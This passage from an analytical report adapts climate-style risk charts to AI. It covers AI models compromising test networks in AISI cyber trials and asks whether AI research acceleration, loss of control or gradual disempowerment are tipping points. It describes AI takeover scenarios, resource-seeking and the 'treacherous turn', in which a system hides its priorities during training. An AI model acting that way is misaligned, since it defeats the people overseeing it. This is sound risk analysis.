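According to KBY Technologies, the median cost of a success was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both sums are small compared with the damage from a serious breach, so the cost would deter few attackers.

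Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network, it had no real users or cloud systems, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of the NCSC's basic standards.

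AISI tested models working alone, so its results don't measure how much more a human attacker achieves with AI than without it. The biology trial, in which novices did no better with AI, is a reason to measure that difference.

Evidence about defenders is thinner. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test version of their own research platform for security mistakes, and found and fixed several real ones. They had no comparison group working without AI, so nobody knows how many they would have found anyway. The head of the NCSC said in November that major software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month, but these fixes protect only those who install them.

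A country's risk depends on both sides together. The invented figures below give the share of attacks that succeed.

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers without AI** | 20% | 5% |
| **Attackers with AI** | 60% | 25% |

If only the attackers adopt AI, their success rate triples from 20% to 60%, but if both sides adopt it, the rate rises only to 25%. AISI's ranges are closest to the bottom-left cell, except that they have no defenders at all. An experiment that measured the success rate in all four cells would help place this transition more than another, harder range would.

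The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. ICAEW's *cyber roundup the risk of falling behind* reports that the agency is still developing Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive AI agents.

With weak defences, the bar therefore turns from yellow to red between rungs 2 and 3, with low confidence. Many organisations fall below the NCSC's basic standards, and a cheap model at rung 3 could probably break into some of them. It is close to a guess whether this would add 18 highly significant incidents a year, because most weakly defended organisations are too small for an attack on them to count as highly significant.

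### From high to very high

The very high risk level requires both a national emergency and defences that have reached their limits. The NCSC recorded no national emergency in its 2025 review, so there is no British case to learn from.

Attacks on essential services are common. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about three-quarters of them were linked to states. State involvement makes the axis less useful here, because a government with its own hackers does not have to wait for a good open-weight model, and AI may add less to what it can already do. In *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years*, the NCSC forecasts when such attacks will happen, but an attack on infrastructure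 is not necessarily an emergency.

To place this transition, a panel would need tests against networks with active defenders, which AISI has said it is developing. It would also need records of how long essential services take to recover and how many depend on the same supplier. Without those, nobody can say how many hospitals one break-in would close.

The limits of defence are also largely unmeasured, but one may be the speed of repair. The NCSC now wants organisations to install fixes on internet-facing systems within hours, but a hurried fix can break the system it is meant to protect. Johnson reports that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have partly caused recent outages in the United States. If attackers can exploit a flaw faster than organisations can safely repair it, working harder on repairs will not help, and defenders will have to disconnect the system or catch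 the intruder inside it.

With weak defences, very high risk might begin between rungs 3 and 4. Confidence is very low, and an IPCC team with this little evidence might well leave the top of the bar uncoloured.

### The same ember with strong defences

With strong defences, organisations would repair exposed systems within hours, take old ones offline, watch for intruders and isolate infected machines automatically, as the FBI now advises. The NCSC officials wrote that best practice could prevent "nearly everything" they had seen. If that means 90%, and AI would add 40 highly significant incidents a year under weak defences, strong defences would cut the addition to four and the bar would be yellow instead of red.

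That estimate is probably too optimistic. The remaining 10% might include the most damaging attacks. The officials could also speak only about attacks that someone had noticed, which exploited known weaknesses and were easy to detect.

The Zero Energy result is a more serious problem because two models took over the network even though AISI had designed it with the NCSC and followed many recommended practices. Preventive measures that work against today's criminals may therefore fail once those criminals have a model at rung 3. Strong defences would then depend on detecting the intruder and responding in time, which the range did not test. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable.

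| Transition | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable to moderate | Rungs 1–2, medium confidence | Rungs 2–3, low confidence |
| Moderate to high | Rungs 2–3, low confidence | Rungs 3–4, very low confidence |
| High to very high | Rungs 3–4, very low confidence | Not placed |

The UK in December 2026 lies between the two columns. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expects open models to match the Zero Energy result during 2027. On these placements, the risk would then be high for weakly defended organisations and moderate for well-defended ones.

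### Weak points in the draft

The criteria depend on how many incidents would have happened without AI, and that baseline was already rising. Highly significant incidents rose from 12 to 18 in a year. ADS's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week* (2025) gives a steeper rise, from 89 to 204, for the wider class of nationally significant attacks. If the count of 18 kept growing by half each year, it would reach about 41 in two years. If the NCSC then recorded 50 incidents, AI would have added 32 measured against a steady baseline of 18, making the bar red, but only nine measured against the rising baseline, making it yellow. Climate scientists can compare today's temperature with that of 1850–1900, but there is no period with today's internet and no AI to use as a baseline for cyberattacks.

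Reporting could also mislead a panel in either direction. AI agents are currently noisy on a network, so investigators probably catch a larger share of their attacks than of a careful human's. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. Recorded attacks could then fall while real ones rose, and the bar would fade as the danger increased. Some attackers now build new software for each target, according to Johnson, which makes it harder to connect incidents.

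Capability also keeps spreading after a release. ARTEX's developers or hosts removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup reports that a search of internet records from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers, but risk can still grow for months while the best model stays on the same rung, because more people become able to use the same level of skill.

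Finally, attackers and defenders use the same tools. ARTEX is itself a program for testing an organisation's defences, and a model that can find a flaw for a criminal can also find it for the system's owner. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears the undergrowth that feeds such fires. If he is right, a model at rung 3 will be most dangerous soon after criminals get it and less dangerous once organisations have repaired or replaced their old systems. A panel would have to redraw the bar every year or so, and some of the red might turn back to yellow.

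## Whether AI has tipping elements

The high risk shown in red on a cyber ember could fall once organisations had repaired or replaced their weak systems. Other risks from AI might not fall, and writers often describe a point of no return for them. The strict definition of tipping that Abrams and colleagues use requires feedback with a loop gain of at least 1, a threshold, and a change that persists after its cause weakens. The usual candidates are AI that speeds up its own development, a sudden loss of human control, and a slow loss of human influence.

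### AI that speeds up AI research

Better AI can do more AI research, which leads to better AI. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe two views of this loop. Some observers expect full automation of AI research and perhaps a rapid acceleration, while others see AI's role in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Both views allow for some feedback, so the disagreement is mostly about its strength.

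Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* tries to estimate that strength. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The paper covers software, meaning algorithms, training methods, data and anything else that gets more out of the same chips. The key quantity is the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once.

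If AI does all the research, each doubling of software doubles the research effort, which brings *r* further doublings of software, and so on. Here *r* serves as the loop gain, counted in doublings.

The climate analogy is imperfect. A climate feedback with a gain below 1 eventually stops adding to the change, whereas AI with *r* below 1 keeps improving, though each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time, so the acceleration sustains itself.

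Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give the rule for how the doublings change:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

Here *p* is how strongly the pace of research responds to extra researchers. The table below sets *p* at 0.5 for illustration and assumes the first doubling takes 30 days, roughly the pace their median estimates imply.

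| *r* | Time taken by the tenth doubling | Share of research AI must do for the gain to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Almost 9 years | Never reaches 1 |
| 1 | 30 days | 100% |
| 1.2 | 18 days | 83% |
| 3.6 | 3 days | 28% |

The last column comes from a simple extension of the model. If AI does a share *s* of the research and a fixed number of people do the rest, the gain is about *s* × *r*, which reaches 1 when *s* is 1/*r*. This assumes AI can partly make up for slow human work by doing more of everything else. If every project has to wait for a person at some stage, the threshold is closer to full automation.

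Davidson and Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and conclude that progress would probably accelerate (about 60%). They rely heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI. The 60% depends on how they spread probability over the range. They treated *r* as equally likely to lie between 0.4 and 1.2 or between 1.2 and 3.6, which gives a 58% chance that it is above 1. If every value in the range were equally likely, the chance would be 81%. The probabilities for Greenland's threshold depended on the same kind of choice.

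In the model, the acceleration eventually ends because *r* falls as software approaches the best that the chips allow, and reaches zero at that limit. Davidson and Houlden place the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can fully automate AI research, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

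### The limit on computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and automating the researchers does not produce more chips. Davidson and Houlden hold the supply of computing power fixed and combine it with labour like this:

research input = labour^α × computing power^(1−α)

With α at 0.5, a hundred times as much labour on the same chips gives only ten times the research input. Because *r* is proportional to α, the median of 1.2 drops to 1 if α is a sixth lower than they assumed. They adjusted their estimate of *r* for the shortage of computing power, but the objection is that they should have adjusted it more, and a slightly larger adjustment would bring the gain below 1.

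A more radical version of the objection disputes the formula's implication that extra labour can always make up for missing chips, at a steadily worse rate. If each new idea needs an experiment of a certain size that nobody can shrink, then at some point additional researchers only lengthen the queue for chips, and the gain from adding them falls towards zero. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their formula makes an important assumption about this. They also report that two other researchers, Erdil and Barnett, doubt that a software-driven explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

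Forethought replies that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need, so researchers can test more ideas each year on the same chips. This is a reasonable answer if small experiments predict how large models will behave. Where they don't, researchers still have to run the large experiments, and the shortage of chips would remain.

### The speed-up in late 2026

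In November 2026, METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

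In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, use these figures to calculate a speed-up factor of about 1.7 from AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They now think that in 2027 a company will probably prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI, unless developers deliberately slow down.

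A speed-up of 1.7 shows that the feedback exists, but not that its gain is above 1. In the climate formula, a gain of about 0.4 is enough to multiply a change by 1.7. A rising speed-up would not show that the gain is above 1 either. While companies are still handing work over to AI, progress can accelerate just because AI does a larger share of the work each month. That source of acceleration ends when AI does all the work, and *r* describes what happens after that.

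The same figures suggest that limited computing power already slows research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double. Progress comes partly from using more chips, so for the total to double, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and chips matter equally in finding improvements, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times. On that estimate, a tenfold speed-up in labour only doubles the pace of overall progress.

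Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. The AI Futures Project had earlier estimated that AI sped up coding about two times, although Anthropic's staff had given an average of four in an April 2026 survey. A METR study found gains of only 1.04 to 1.2, and the project treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. METR thought those gains were too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. If the staff's reports are far too high, either something other than AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress or chips matter less than Cotra assumed. The second possibility would make a gain above 1 more likely.

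Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That is some evidence against the objection about chips, at least in the short term. But Anthropic's supply of chips is also growing, so the finding doesn't test the case Davidson and Houlden model, in which the supply is fixed.

Whether an explosion in AI research would persist depends on whether we mean the research itself or its discoveries. Abrams and colleagues use the example of a microphone too close to a loudspeaker, which squeals until someone intervenes. The research would similarly stop without a constant supply of electricity and chips. The discoveries would remain, because nobody can make everyone forget a widely known algorithm. If the chips came back, research would resume from the level it had reached.

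### A sudden loss of control

The second candidate is an AI system that irreversibly escapes human control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. On this hypothesis, existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent decline, comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent AI.

The argument is that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In an example that the textbook writers Russell and Norvig attribute to Marvin Minsky, an AI told to prove a mathematical theorem takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

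Such a takeover could involve feedback, because each computer or bank account the system controls may help it obtain the next. But the argument covers only why a system would seek more resources. It doesn't establish how strong the feedback would be, which depends on the defences the system meets. Opponents who notice the first theft may make the second one harder.

The threshold would be the point at which people can no longer shut the system down. Such a point plausibly exists, but it would depend on the AI's abilities, its access to other computers and how closely people watch it, so in the terms of Abrams and colleagues it is a surface rather than a single level of capability. It may also be hard to see coming. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) discusses the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well during training and shows different priorities only when it is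 capable enough to act on them. In that case, its earlier good behaviour would not be evidence that the threshold was far off.

The speed of AI progress also matters. People might be unable to control a level of capability that arrives after one year, even if they could have controlled it after ten years of preparation. Similarly, a fast rise in carbon dioxide can collapse an ocean current that would survive a slow one. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers. If they are right, rapid progress in AI research could cause a loss of control that slower progress would have avoided.

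This process passes the persistence test, but only because Kasirzadeh's definition requires it to, and irreversibility alone doesn't make a tipping point.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument itself uses two different meanings of intelligence. The claim that AI will outstrip people requires general intelligence, which would include the ability to reconsider one's goals, while the claim that an AI could have any goal requires only skill at reaching a given goal. A defender can answer that being able to question a goal doesn't mean wanting to change it. Neither argument establishes how likely a takeover is at a particular level of capability, which an ember would need.

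### Many small disruptions

Kasirzadeh's own proposal is the accumulative hypothesis. On this view, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. She borrows from systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance spreads through connected parts, grows through feedback and may push the whole system into a different state. She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which many minor emissions add up to a significant total.

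Her example is a scenario set in 2040. AI-made fakes have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. Surveillance, for instance, provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance.

This closely resembles noise-induced tipping, in which smaller and smaller disturbances are enough to tip a system as the driver nears its threshold. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI is the driver. It weakens society's ability to absorb shocks, so the shock that finally causes a collapse could be one that society would once have survived easily. Most of the cause would be the earlier weakening.

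Harms can accumulate without tipping, though. A hundred separate frauds do a hundred times the damage of one, which is serious but involves no threshold. Kasirzadeh's argument requires the harms to reinforce one another strongly enough that decline continues by itself. She describes plausible feedback loops that might do this, but she doesn't estimate how strong any of them is and leaves the thresholds for other work to set.

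The persistence claim is doubtful. Societies have recovered from shocks such as the Black Death, which Grey and Segerie say killed a third of Europe. They also cite work estimating that a permanent collapse is extremely unlikely. But this history of recovery from sudden disasters is weaker evidence about a world that no longer needs human labour, because people rebuilding after a plague did not have to compete with machines that could do their work.

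### A slow loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose the ability to steer society even if no AI is hostile and everything keeps running smoothly. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Economic power can then buy political influence, which can lead to laws that speed up the replacement of people.

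Competition provides the feedback. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outperform one that waits for human approval, so the second company does the same. Each then depends on suppliers and customers that also use AI, which makes it harder to return to human decisions. No one has measured whether this loop has a gain above 1. Laws requiring human approval, or customers who prefer dealing with people, would lower the gain.

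This candidate probably fails the threshold test. Human influence could decline in proportion to the work that AI takes over, with no point at which the loss suddenly speeds up. It would then be a threshold-free feedback, like the loss of Arctic summer sea ice, but could still be as harmful as a tipping element.

The case for persistence is stronger. Workers can strike effectively only while employers need them, so when they lose influence they also lose a means of regaining it. Grey and Segerie describe a related problem, enfeeblement, in which people who rely on AI for thinking may lose the skills they would need to manage without it. Such lock-in need not be permanent. Abrams and colleagues note that cities can change their infrastructure, though usually only over decades as they replace it.

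The obvious objection is that people would still own the companies and have the vote. If AI systems do what their owners ask, those owners could ask them to warn of lost influence and help prevent it. This objection is stronger for people who own a lot of AI than for those who own none. In countries that live on oil revenue, governments depend less on taxpayers and many are unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Having strong institutions before the change may therefore matter more than how much work AI takes over.

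| Process | Self-sustaining feedback | Threshold | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Feedback exists, gain above 1 undecided | Undecided | Discoveries pass, the pace fails |
| Sudden loss of control | Undecided | Plausible, location unknown | Passes by definition |
| Accumulating disruptions | Undecided | Undecided | Passes by definition, doubtful in practice |
| Slow loss of influence | Undecided | Probably fails | Undecided, but plausible |

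### Evidence without past collapses

Abrams and colleagues rate climate thresholds as relatively well defined because researchers can often identify them from models and past climates. Researchers still disagree considerably about Greenland's threshold, but its ice sheet has probably collapsed before, and any model of it has to be consistent with the laws of physics.

No society has automated its research, so the closest available evidence for *r* is the record of how fast software improved as companies hired more human researchers. Using that record assumes that extra AI researchers will have the same effect as extra people. No law of nature fixes *r* the way the melting point of ice limits an ice-sheet model, so *r* could change when researchers exhaust one kind of improvement or discover another.

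Direct measurement is possible, but outsiders see little of it. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and even people with access can disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

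There is even less evidence on accumulating harm. Grey and Segerie note that the AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, but a count of incidents can't show whether society is becoming fragile. Recovery times would be more useful. Researchers could record how long hospitals take to reopen after similar cyberattacks, or how long a false story keeps circulating after a correction. Steadily slower recovery would support Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, though such signals have proved hard to interpret in the climate.

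### Thresholds that people can move

People can read a forecast about AI and change what they do, whereas an ice sheet melts in the same way whether or not anyone has published its threshold. Abrams and colleagues rate the thresholds of social systems as the weakest of any they compare, because people can anticipate a threshold and act to avoid or trigger it.

Human review of AI research is a simple example. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand new developments, check their safety or assess the legal risk. If a law instead required people to do a fifth of the work on every new model, AI's share would stop at 80%, below the 83% at which the gain reaches 1 when *r* is 1.2. The software would be no less capable, but the loop would no longer accelerate by itself. If *r* were 3.6, the same law would not prevent the acceleration, because the gain would reach 1 when AI did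 only 28% of the work.

People can also move a threshold closer. A company that expects AI to replace its researchers within a year may buy more chips and drop its slowest safety checks to get there before its rivals. The laboratory games on climate thresholds are discouraging, because groups that could have avoided a loss by cooperating often failed to when they didn't know exactly where the threshold was.

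Forecasts of AI thresholds are hard to check afterwards. Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast is conditional on there being no substantial slowdown, but the same article calls for developers to pause or slow down. If 2027 passes without the AI they expect, the feedback gain may have been below 1, or developers may have heeded the call. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a record of how fast research was going and what limits companies had accepted at the time.
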